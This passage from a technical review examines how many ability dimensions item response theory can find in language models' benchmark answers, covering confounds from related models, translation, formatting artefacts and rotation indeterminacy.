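In the MIRT formula, where the log-odds of a correct answer are a·θ + d, an ability shows up only if some questions require it and the models differ in it. Suppose one of the abilities is reading French. If every question is in English, all the loadings on French are zero and the ability has no effect on the answers. If some questions are in French but every model reads it equally well, with θ = c, then French adds the same amount, a × c, to every model's log-odds on a given question. The fit absorbs that amount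 into the question's intercept d, so French questions look a little easier or harder and no French dimension appears.

Two real abilities can also merge. If every model's coding ability is k times its maths ability, then

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = (a₁ + k a₂)θ₁

and one dimension does the work of both. It would split in two as soon as someone added a few models that code well and calculate badly.

Milder cases include Ai2's safety dimension, which came from a collection of mostly safety benchmarks, and the skill in Maimon and colleagues' analysis that largely describes Gemini 1.5 Pro.

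### Dimensions that come from the test

A dimension can also come from a feature of the test that nobody meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an old collection of simple reasoning puzzles. One type tests deduction by asking, for example, what Emily is afraid of if she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. A factor analysis of models' answers gave each item loadings on three factors, and clustering the items by these loadings produced three groups.

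The groups match the items' answers almost exactly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" are in one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" are in another, and 446 of the 449 with the answer "mouse" or "cat" are in the third. The logic is the same in every item, so the factors seem to reflect which animals a model tends to name. A model that says "wolf" because people are usually afraid of wolves could score high on one of these dimensions without being good at deduction.

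Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for such effects across the later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the answers of about 4,240 models to 20,743 items from its six benchmarks. They worry about *structural confounding*, meaning that a benchmark score may combine general capability, factors specific to the benchmark, near-duplicate items and artefacts of the evaluation in unknown proportions.

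They repeatedly drew random samples of items and fitted six possible structures to each sample. The table gives the median results. CFI measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between items. A perfect fit scores 1, and the usual standard is 0.95. AUC is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

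| Structure | CFI | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One factor per benchmark, with a general factor behind them | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One factor per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| A general factor plus one per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

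Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, the *bifactor* model. Each item loads on the general factor and on a factor for its own benchmark, which captures what the benchmark's items have in common beyond general capability. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the variance in its estimates reflected real differences between models. The benchmark factors were less reliable, at 0.68 for instruction following (IFEval), 0.62 for mathematics, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. Sampling more items would raise these figures, but with this many items, a separate score for BBH or GPQA would be mostly noise.

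The AUC column is weaker evidence for the bifactor model than it looks. A model with freely correlated factors includes the uncorrelated version as a special case and has only 15 more parameters, so with data from thousands of language models the two should predict about equally well. The fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.55 suggests a fault in the estimation or the scoring.

No structure accounted for all the correlations, and this result matters more to sceptics. Some pairs of items were still more closely correlated than their factors could explain. Hardy and colleagues show how an artefact could cause this. Models may differ in how reliably they put their answers in the required format. If two items depend on this with strengths b₁ and b₂, they share extra covariance of b₁b₂ times the variance in formatting reliability, even if their subjects are unrelated. A dimension that an analyst adds to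 improve the fit may therefore represent formatting.

Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the benchmark labels, so that a "maths" factor might cover a random mixture of items. The more flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a factor measures the ability its name suggests.

Hardy and colleagues' analysis of rankings needs more caution. They ranked the models by the general factor, after controlling for features such as who had submitted each model. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there. The researchers attribute the changes at the top to noise in the leaderboard. But a model's leaderboard average also rises if it is unusually good at maths or at following instructions, and the general factor leaves those strengths out by design, so some of the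 models that fell may have been specialists.

### One ability or two in MMLU

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) did a similar audit of MMLU alone, using the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 questions. They conclude that MMLU mainly measures how well a model retrieves facts, and that its average score does not separate this from reasoning.

As part of their case, they estimated each question's difficulty with a 2PL model and tried to predict it from nine features of the text, such as the longest chain of logical steps and the share of words that are part of names. The features explained only 3.6% of the variance in difficulty. Questions with more names were harder in science and maths, but names made no difference in other subjects. This was the only contrast between the two groups of subjects that remained significant after the strictest statistical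 correction.

That contrast isn't evidence about how many abilities MMLU measures. In the 2PL, the difficulty b can depend on the wording in any way, even a different way in each subject, while every answer still depends on the same single ability θ.

In their other test, which is more relevant, Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for science and maths and another for everything else, and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.965. Adding the second ability raised the log-likelihood of held-out answers by 243.6. That is far more than chance would produce, but it averages about 0.00035 per answer over 703,696 answers.

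One general ability seems to win easily here, yet a sceptic can say that the figure of 0.965 belongs to the pool as much as to MMLU. The models range from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion, so differences in overall strength drown out everything else. To see how much this matters, write a model's science ability as g + u and its other ability as g − u, where g is overall strength, u is specialisation, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between the abilities is then

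r = (V_g − V_u) / (V_g + V_u)

where V_g and V_u are the variances of g and u. A correlation of 0.965 means that V_u is about 1.8% of V_g. Now take a pool in which overall strength varies only a third as much, perhaps because all the models are of similar size, and leave the specialisation alone. V_g is nine times smaller and the correlation falls to 0.72. If overall strength varied a tenth as much, the correlation would be −0.28. Models with the same degree of specialisation can thus look like evidence for one ability or for two opposed ones, depending on the company they keep.

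Paquin and Jain also point out a practical drawback, which is that 11 of the 50 models with the best overall averages (22%) are not among the 50 best at science and maths. But when they replaced the 19 science and maths subjects with random sets of whole subjects, the average turnover was also 22%, which shows that a shorter test reorders the top of a ranking whatever its subject.

### Benchmark averages inside the vectors

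If a learned vector mostly reflects the tests, a model's average on each benchmark should be enough to reconstruct much of it. An experiment by Patel and colleagues comes close to showing this. They gave LOCUS invented answers that matched a real model only in its ten benchmark averages, and the real model's vector was nearly always among the ten nearest to the vector LOCUS produced.

The vectors may still carry other information. Looking at ten neighbours out of 112 models is a coarse test, especially when so many of the models are related. Seven are versions of Vicuna, a chatbot adapted from Llama, and an invented vector could land among them without closely matching any one of them. A router might depend on small differences between neighbours to choose between them.

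A sharper test would use the vectors from the invented answers to predict the models' real answers. If the predictions were as good as those from the real vectors, the pattern of successes within each benchmark would add nothing. Patel and colleagues don't report this comparison, though simple averages over similar questions predict about as well as LOCUS.

The answers contain more information than benchmark averages. Each model agrees with its nearest neighbour in the LOCUS space on about 79% of questions. Two models with average accuracy on every benchmark in the EmbedLLM dataset, but otherwise unrelated answers, would agree on about 58%. Part of the difference must come from questions that nearly all models answer correctly or nearly all answer incorrectly, and a single difficulty value per question would explain that part.

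### Related models as test-takers

The assumption that models are independent test-takers is especially weak on public leaderboards, where many entries are fine-tunes (versions with some further training) of the same base model, merges of several fine-tunes, or compressed copies. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 entries included 869 distinct models, which covered only 50 combinations of base family and size.

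A standard formula from survey statistics shows what this does to the sample. If n models fall into equal groups of m, and the answers within a group correlate at r, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. For 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 95, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 55. Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for estimating how difficult each question is. That seems fair for rough estimates, because 95 independent models give an item's pass rate to within about five percentage points. Loadings on several dimensions need much more data.

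Related models can also create a dimension. If a fraction f of the pool shares a quirk that shifts its answers by δ, the quirk adds f(1 − f)δ² to the variance. Llama models make up 319 of Paquin and Jain's 1,000, so a quirk common to all of them would add 0.22δ². The same quirk in one model would add 0.001δ², too little for an analyst to notice. The dimension would be large because Llama is popular among people who fine-tune models.

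Paquin and Jain checked whether models from different families with the same overall ability had the same chance of passing each item. The difference from Llama models was moderate or large on 30% of items for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. This might mean that families have different strengths. But if most of the Solar entries descend from one base model, its descendants will repeat that model's lucky guesses, which will then look like strengths of the whole family.

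Picking one model per family wouldn't necessarily make the rows independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 14 or 15 small models on four sets of questions. After allowing for a common tendency to misjudge quantities of a certain size, different models' errors on the same questions had correlations between 0.40 and 0.69. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. In a correctness matrix, an error that every model makes only makes the item harder, but an error that half the pool makes can look like the lack of an ability.

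### Changing the pool

The table shows how closely item estimates from different pools of models correlate. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports two checks on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with a pool of 122 models from 17 developers. One redraws 72 models at random from the pool, and the other leaves out one developer at a time. Instead of fitting a formula, both checks take an item's average score as its difficulty, and its correlation with the score on all the other items as its discrimination. Paquin and Jain ran two further checks on the 2PL difficulties in MMLU.

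| Pools compared | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 72 redrawn models and the original 72 | 0.992 | 0.973 |
| All developers and all but one | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Two random halves of 1,000 models | 0.992 | not reported |
| 99 early models and 606 recent ones | 0.832 | not reported |

The highest figures come from the easiest checks. Removing Qwen, the developer with the most entries, still leaves 95 of the 122 models common to the full and reduced pools. Paquin and Jain's random halves have no entries in common, but they contain much the same families, so their agreement can't show what would happen with different families.

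The early and recent models also differ in their mix of families. The early group consists of Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 models, and the recent one includes Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma. Noise alone would limit the correlation between the two groups' difficulty estimates to about 0.967, so the correlation corrected for noise is 0.832 / 0.967 = 0.86. Its square is 0.74, which means that about a quarter of the variance in difficulty is specific to one generation of models. A question's difficulty is fairly stable, but it depends partly on the models tested. None of these checks covers the loadings of a multidimensional model, on which the meaning of an ability vector depends.

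### Changing the language

Translating the questions is a harsher test, because it changes all the wording but keeps the content and the models the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They gave 250 maths word problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models. They then fitted the item parameters separately in each language and compared the results.

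Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. The average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for the maths problems and 0.52 for MMLU. On the maths problems, it ranged from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both tests. Dhar and colleagues also refitted the formulas to separate halves of the pool within each language and found strong agreement, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences between languages.

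The discrimination result is more worrying for ability vectors, because discrimination is a one-dimensional loading. If the items that best separate strong models from weak ones differ between English and Swahili, then estimates of "maths ability" in the two languages depend on different questions.

Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues also checked whether the difficulty of individual items changed by more or less than that of the rest. Compared with English, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly in this way. The average shift on the maths problems was 1.14 log-odds, which would change a 0.50 chance of success to 0.24 or 0.76.

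### The reply

Defenders of ability vectors can answer that all measurement of abilities depends on the tests and on who takes them. An IQ of 100 is the average score of a particular population on a particular set of tests, but few people conclude that IQ scores describe only the tests.

IRT also offers a better reply to the sceptic than this comparison. If the formula is right, an item's parameters should be the same in any pool of models, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the ability scale. Testers call this *invariance*, and researchers can check for it. On the evidence so far, difficulty is reasonably stable when the pool changes and less stable when the language changes, while discrimination is very unstable across languages.

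The abilities may be real despite such a failure. A maths problem in Swahili requires both maths and Swahili, but Dhar and colleagues fitted only formulas with a single ability, which can account for a model's knowledge of Swahili only through the item parameters. A formula with a separate dimension for the language might remove much of the shift. If it did, the sceptic would have found a missing dimension, which could be added to the vector.

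Hardy and colleagues also give defenders some support. The general factor kept reappearing when they changed the sample of items, and its relationship with model size had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no variation between samples. But all the samples came from one leaderboard, so this shows stability across items more than across kinds of test.

Researchers can reduce the dependence further by keeping one model from each family, or by adding a term for each model's origin to the formula, as Hardy and colleagues did. They can also use a wider range of questions, and drop or retranslate those that behave differently in different groups.

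Broad coverage has a limit, though, because nobody has defined the full set of questions or models to be covered. A psychologist who wants to test the adults of a country can try to draw a random sample of them. Nobody has a list of all the questions that people might put to a language model, and the pool of models is whatever companies release and volunteers fine-tune. Adding ten maths benchmarks to a score matrix would give maths a larger share of the variance without changing any model, and without an agreed mixture of questions, an analyst could not tell whether the new share or the old one was right.

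## How many dimensions do the data support?

Published answers range from 1 to about 256. Haznitrama and colleagues kept one factor, BenchMIRT has two dominant dimensions, Maimon and colleagues describe eight skills, and Yao and colleagues got their best predictions from vectors of about 256 numbers. These researchers used different tests and models, and also counted different things.

One approach is to count the dimensions needed to explain most of the variance. This leaves out real dimensions that explain only a little of it, and the count depends on what share is taken as "most".

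Others use a statistical criterion, such as parallel analysis, to test whether a dimension stands out from noise. The result depends on the details of the method and the amount of data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied parallel analysis to their safety benchmarks, the version that matched their factor analysis kept three factors and the version based on PCA kept two. In a smaller table than Paquin and Jain's, noise would have hidden the slight difference between their two MMLU abilities, which correlated at 0.977 in a second analysis.

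A third approach is to fit one dimension, then two, then three, and keep the number that best predicts answers left out of the fit. An extra dimension improves prediction only if the pattern it captures outweighs the error in estimating its loadings. That error tends to shrink as the table of answers grows, so larger tables tend to support more dimensions. Researchers also use judgement. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) uses three dimensions for 5,055 language models and 858 questions, because the structure was stable and interpretable across random splits of the data.

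Some figures simply assume the answer. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, conclude that 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam measure one general ability. Their main evidence is that a general factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance. But they calculated this from the discriminations in a 2PL, which has only one ability. They turned each discrimination into a loading, λ = a / √(1 + a²), and then computed

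ω = (Σλ)² / [ (Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²) ]

This formula for ω has no term for a second factor, and with hundreds of items it gives a high value almost regardless of the data. If all 428 loadings were only 0.3, ω would still be 0.98. A later version of the paper (2026) uses a better basis for comparison, simulated answers in which each subject has its own ability.

### What averaging removes

A correctness matrix can have more dimensions than the score matrix made from it. Suppose that every benchmark consists half of calculation questions and half of recall questions, and that four language models have these chances of answering correctly:

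| | Calculation | Recall | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Apart from random variation, all the benchmarks give the same four averages, so one dimension explains the whole score matrix. On single questions, overall strength raises or lowers a model's probability of a correct answer by 0.15, while its leaning towards calculation or recall changes it by 0.20. The leaning accounts for 0.20² / (0.15² + 0.20²) = 64% of the variance in these probabilities, but averaging over each benchmark's questions removes it entirely. If half of the benchmarks had 60% calculation questions and the other half had 40%, the leaning would account for only 7% of the variance in the score matrix.

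Averaging also removes most of the luck in single answers. In this example, overall strength explains 9% of the variance in single answers, but 92% of the variance in averages over 100 questions. A percentage from a score matrix therefore can't be compared with one from a correctness matrix.

### Two numbers for 133 benchmarks

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent language models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were public. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the table of scores is approximately *rank 2*, meaning that two numbers per model largely determine its scores.

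They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them with a method called Soft-Impute. It fills the gaps with guesses, finds the closest approximation to the full table with a chosen number of dimensions, replaces the guesses with the approximation's values, and repeats. The error was lowest with two dimensions and rose when they added more. Two dimensions also worked best when they learned the dimensions from older models and used them to predict newer models' scores.

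This is good evidence that two dimensions are most useful for filling in this table, but weaker evidence that only two exist. Each added dimension requires 217 more numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, and a benchmark has only about 20 known scores on average. A third dimension could be real but too hard to estimate from so few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also measured the *median* percentage error, which might hardly change if a dimension affected only a minority of the scores.

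A second check used the largest groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores. Two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variance in each group. But the groups were small, ranging from 4 benchmarks and 42 models to 13 benchmarks and 6 models. A group with 4 benchmarks can show at most four dimensions, and one with 6 models can show at most five after the benchmark averages are subtracted.

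The first dimension in the filled-in table is overall capability, as in other score matrices. The second has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Four of the five models closest to the coding end are versions of Claude, and Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component also had Claude models at one end and hard mathematics at the other. The benchmarks' ages may partly explain this contrast, since AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 are at the mathematics end, while the coding end includes BigCodeBench and MBPP+, which date from 2024 or earlier. Few models are likely to have scores on both groups, so the contrast probably depends heavily on filled-in cells.

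BenchPress, the predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend, also uses slightly more than two dimensions. They took the number two from Soft-Impute, but BenchPress adds its two dimensions to each model's average. That average raises or lowers all of a model's predictions, so in MIRT terms it is a third dimension with the same loading on every benchmark.

### One to ten dimensions on HarmBench

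Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the answers of 81 language models to 398 HarmBench items and counted an answer as a pass only if two judging models both gave it the top mark. They compared formulas with different numbers of dimensions by fitting each one to 80% of the individual answers, rather than to averages, and predicting the rest.

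The table shows the average binary cross-entropy per answer, so lower is better. Stewart and colleagues report the loss on held-out answers. The loss on training answers follows from their AIC values, since AIC is twice the total training loss plus twice the number of parameters.

| Formula | Dimensions | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.466 | 0.470 |
| Three-parameter (allows for guessing) | 1 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
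| Exploratory MIRT | 2 | 0.244 | 0.287 |
| Exploratory MIRT | 3 | 0.243 | 0.284 |
| Exploratory MIRT | 10 | 0.247 | 0.284 |
| Confirmatory, by type of request | 3 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
| Confirmatory, by type of harm | 7 | 0.218 | 0.255 |

Most of the large apparent gain from the 2PL to two dimensions comes from a bad 2PL fit. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the 2PL should fit the training answers at least as well. But the 2PL's training loss was 0.466, while the Rasch model's loss was 0.330 even on held-out answers, so the 2PL search must have stopped far from the best solution. The three-parameter formula gives a fairer figure for one dimension, 0.322.

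The flat curve from two to ten dimensions doesn't show that two are enough. A ten-dimensional formula can do everything a two-dimensional one can, so its training loss should be lower, but here it is slightly higher. The confirmatory formula with three dimensions is a special case of the exploratory one, yet it fits the training answers better. Either the priors or the search must have kept the exploratory fits from making much use of the extra dimensions.

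The comparison does show that one dimension is too few. The confirmatory formula has three dimensions, for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. It beat the best one-dimensional formula in all five random splits of the answers. Dividing the items the same way also improved the Rasch model, from 0.330 to 0.263, so the gain doesn't depend on letting discriminations vary.

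Copyright requests explain much of the difference. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on requests in a scenario, but only at 0.451 with ability on copyright requests. Ai2 had also found that HarmBench's copyright items depend less on its safety dimension. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's success on these items depends mostly on what text it memorised. When they removed these items, a second dimension still lowered the held-out loss from 0.293 to 0.278. That gain is small, but more than 40 times the gain per answer from Paquin and Jain's second ability in MMLU.

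### From 16 to 512 numbers on the EmbedLLM dataset

The methods that use question embeddings have much longer vectors. Yao and colleagues tried a range of lengths for JE-IRT, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose with length up to about 256 numbers. EmbedLLM uses 252 numbers, but JE-IRT beat it with 16 when using the larger of its two text encoders, and with about 64 when using the same encoder as EmbedLLM.

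Patel and colleagues found that vector length had almost no effect on LOCUS's accuracy. When they trained it on 1,024 questions per language model, it predicted 69.97% of answers correctly with vectors of 16 numbers, 70.34% with 256 and 69.89% with 512. Accuracy didn't rise steadily between 16 and 256 either, and it was slightly lower with 32 numbers than with 16.

A best length of 256 can't mean 256 abilities, because the dataset has only 112 language models. With 112 dimensions, each model could have its own. The first model's vector would be (1, 0, 0, …), the second's (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. If each question's loadings were the 112 models' log-odds of answering it correctly, the product a·θ would reproduce any table of log-odds, even one with no pattern. A linear formula with 112 or more dimensions therefore doesn't limit the table's rank. Its vectors may still be shorter than the full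 list of answers, but they don't compress the differences between models into fewer dimensions.

Nearly the same limit applies to JE-IRT, although it is not quite linear because it also subtracts the length of the question's vector. We can rotate the space so that all 112 language models' vectors use only the first 112 axes. The other 144 numbers in a question's vector then affect the predictions only through their combined length, so one number can replace them. This means 113 dimensions can reproduce every prediction that JE-IRT makes with 256 for these models and any fixed set of questions. If accuracy improves beyond 113 dimensions, the reason must be that a wider network is better at turning text into vectors, or easier to train.

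LOCUS has no such limit in either direction, because its predictor is a neural network. In principle, a large enough network could assign each language model a single number and use it to look up everything learned about that model. The number of dimensions in a LOCUS vector therefore doesn't show how many abilities there are, and a flat curve isn't surprising.

Yao and colleagues also measure how many dimensions the trained vectors actually use. If each principal component of the models' vectors has a share λ of the variance, the *effective rank* is

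exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Two components with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Yao and colleagues found an effective rank far above 1 that kept rising as they made the vectors longer. They take this as evidence that abilities are not low-dimensional. But if the answers determined the number of dimensions, we would expect the effective rank to level off as the vectors got longer. Directions that hardly affect predictions can still contribute variance, as they seem to have done when Patel and colleagues refitted EmbedLLM's vectors.

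### Is there a single ranking?

Yao and colleagues argue that one ability cannot be enough. The 2PL assumes that a model with higher ability is more likely to pass every item, and they offer two kinds of evidence that real models violate this assumption.

An initial 2PL fit to 3,000 questions from the EmbedLLM dataset allowed negative discriminations, and many came out negative or close to zero. On 42.5% of the questions, the fit also predicted that nearly all the language models would succeed or nearly all would fail, whereas the models were unanimous on only 2.7%.

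Noise could produce many of the negative values. Suppose half of the 112 models pass an item and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the discrimination is then about 0.19, so an item with a true discrimination of 0.2 will get a negative estimate about one time in seven. If only 4% pass, as on the average ASDiv question, this happens about one time in three. Related models make the estimates noisier still.

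Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that such estimates can be unreliable in a small pool of models. They split their models in half, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

Faulty or uninformative items, such as those in GPQA, ASDiv and SocialIQA, are another likely cause. If every model guesses on an item, its discrimination should be zero, which is not evidence of a second ability. A wrong answer key can make the discrimination negative.

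The 42.5% figure isn't good evidence against a single ability either. Yao and colleagues may have counted a model as predicted to succeed whenever its chance was above one half. If every model has a chance between 0.1 and 0.4, that rule predicts that all of them fail, even though some should pass according to the formula. Alternatively, the chances may have been close to 0 or 1. But when a 2PL reaches maximum likelihood, the average predicted chance on each question equals the share of models that passed it. If the predictions were nearly certain and nearly unanimous on a question that divided the models, the fit had not reached maximum likelihood.

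Yao and colleagues also compared the formulas on the same answers they had used for fitting. The 2PL reproduced 82% of them, and MIRT with 64 to 128 dimensions reproduced 89% to 93%. But MIRT with 64 dimensions has about 202,000 adjustable numbers for 336,000 answers, compared with about 6,000 for the 2PL, so it would reproduce more answers even if there were only one ability.

Their other argument is that strong models often miss questions that weaker ones answer correctly. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger model got wrong. They say this share should be near zero if models fall in a single order of ability, but it was larger for many pairs on MathQA and GSM8K.

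The 2PL predicts only the chance of a correct answer, so even with one dimension, a stronger model can miss items that a weaker one passes. Only a strict order would rule this out. If the stronger model has a 0.8 chance on every item and answers are independent given ability, it will miss on average 20% of the items that the weaker one passes. The share is lower when difficulty varies. Suppose the stronger model has a 0.95 chance on easy items and 0.65 on hard ones, while the weaker one has 0.8 and 0.2. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the stronger model will miss on average 11% of what the weaker one passes. On MathQA, where the average accuracy is only 0.33, much larger shares would be normal. To support more than one dimension, Yao and colleagues would need to show that the shares are larger than a fitted one-dimensional formula predicts.

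A language model that always gives the same answer isn't subject to chance, so if a weaker model reliably passes an item that a stronger one reliably fails, a single ranking of the models fails on that item. But separate quirks on individual items wouldn't amount to a second ability. For that, the same models would have to do unexpectedly well on many related items.

Yao and colleagues' routing experiment provides more persuasive evidence. If one model were best on every question, choosing between models couldn't help. The model with the best overall average answered 55.6% of test questions correctly, but choosing the best model for each benchmark raised this to 62.0%. Some of the gain may come from how answers were marked. On ASDiv, the models chosen by LOCUS answered about 65% of questions correctly, while the average model scored 4%, so the marking program probably accepted some models'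 answers and rejected most answers from the others. ASDiv could account for about four points of the 6.4-point gain. The rest is modest evidence that different models are best at different things.

### What would settle the number

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) fitted one-ability formulas to 24 language models' answers to 500 MMLU questions, simulated new answers from the formulas, and compared them with the real ones. If one ability is enough, the real and simulated answers should look alike.

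Simulating answers from a single ability matters because scoring answers as ones and zeros can create a false second dimension. Questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly, even if they all depend on the same ability. In one of Ali's tables, independent answers would give eigenvalues up to about 25.4, but simulations with one ability typically gave a *second* eigenvalue of 28.2. Stewart and colleagues compared HarmBench's eigenvalues with those of independent answers, so the extra eigenvalues they found don't by themselves rule out a single ability.

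The second eigenvalue of the real answers was 49.9. Three formulas that assume a single ability and allow for guessing each produced a lower value in at least 99% of simulations. Ali then moved the answer options to different letters, and the questions' loadings on the second dimension followed the letter of the correct answer, not the question's content. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Leaving it out lowered the eigenvalue to 35.0, which a single ability could explain.

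When Ali gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the options in all four positions, the second eigenvalue no longer stood out. A slight excess in later eigenvalues depended on a few models, including near-duplicates. But 24 models are too few to rule out a modest second ability. In simulations with a second ability for science and maths, Ali's test detected the second ability more than 90% of the time when it was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong.

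A larger version of this comparison could settle the number for a particular correctness matrix:

1. Collect answers from several hundred language models with few near-duplicates. Vary the order of the options, remove faulty items, and ask each question several times to separate luck from lasting differences.
2. Fit the same formula with one dimension, two, three and so on, using the same priors. Check that the training loss falls as the number rises, which it didn't do on HarmBench.
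3. Record how well each fit predicts held-out answers.
4. Simulate a new matrix from each fit and repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.

If the real matrix and the one simulated from two dimensions gave the same curve of held-out losses, there would be no reason to add a third dimension. If held-out loss kept falling on the real matrix after it levelled off on the simulated one, two dimensions would be too few.

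## Do the dimensions have a meaning that the data fix?

The answers don't determine where the axes of the ability space point, so two researchers can agree that a correctness matrix has two dimensions but disagree about what they are. One might call them maths and law, and the other overall strength and a leaning towards law. Both descriptions can fit every answer equally well.

In the MIRT formula, a model's ability vector θ appears only in the product a·θ. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning a table of numbers that turns, stretches or skews the space in a way that another matrix can undo. Replace every ability vector θ by Mθ and every loading vector a by (M⁻¹)ᵀa, the inverse transpose of M times a. Then

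(M⁻¹)ᵀa · Mθ = aᵀM⁻¹Mθ = aᵀθ = a·θ

All the predictions stay the same. Statisticians call this freedom rotation indeterminacy, although M can do more than rotate. Chen and Zhang explain that if the analyst fixes the variance of each ability at 1, M can still change the correlations between abilities. If the analyst also requires the abilities to be uncorrelated, only rotations and reflections remain.

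Collecting more answers can't make the abilities and loadings unique. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) points out that they would not be unique even if we knew the true probability in every cell. It proves that its method recovers nearly all the loadings under the best possible rotation, but finding that rotation would require knowing the true loadings.

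### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

In the MIRT example, model A has the ability vector (2, 0) and model B has (0.5, 1.5), where the first number is maths and the second is law. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (maths + law) / √2 and (law − maths) / √2. The questions' loadings change in the same way.

| | Maths | Law | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of A | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
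| Abilities of B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Loadings of question 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Loadings of question 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

For A on question 1, the old axes give 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. The new axes give 1.41 × 0.71 + (−1.41) × (−0.71), which is also 2 apart from rounding, so A's chance of answering correctly is still 0.82.

On the old axes, model A is good at maths and model B is good at law. On the new ones, the two are equally strong overall, but A is relatively better at maths and B at law. The answers fit both descriptions equally well, so part of the dispute over whether models have one general ability or a few nameable ones is about the choice of axes. Researchers can still disagree about facts, such as how much the models vary in each direction.

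The sign of each axis is arbitrary too. If we call A's maths ability −2 and give question 1 a loading of −1, the product is still 2. The order of the axes is also arbitrary, so even after an analyst settles the directions of four axes, there are 2⁴ × 4! = 384 ways to write the same result.

### What can fix the axes

Something other than the answers has to determine the directions of the dimensions. The oldest proposal is to choose directions that give *simple structure*, in which each item depends on as few dimensions as possible. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) traces this idea to books that the psychologist Thurstone published in 1935 and 1947. Thurstone could search for a rotation of the dimensions with this structure, but he couldn't be sure he had found the sparsest one.

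*Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) describes a modern version in which the analyst first fits the formula with any convenient axes, then searches for the transformation that minimises a measure of how far the loadings are from being sparse. One such measure is the sum of the loadings' absolute values. For a pure maths question with loadings (1, 0) and a pure law question with (0, 1), the sum is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 2.83, so the original axes are the better choice by this measure. The sum of the *squared* loadings is 2 in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. Even the sparsest solution doesn't determine the order or signs of the dimensions.

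In their review of IRT, Chen and colleagues describe an alternative, the Lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the loadings during the fit. This sets many loadings to exactly zero, so it also estimates the Q-matrix.

Rotating the axes to make the loadings sparse can recover the right dimensions when enough items load on only one. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) tested this on simulated data with three dimensions. Rotation worked well even when only a quarter of the items loaded on a single dimension. Whether it can recover more complicated patterns of zero loadings is still an open problem.

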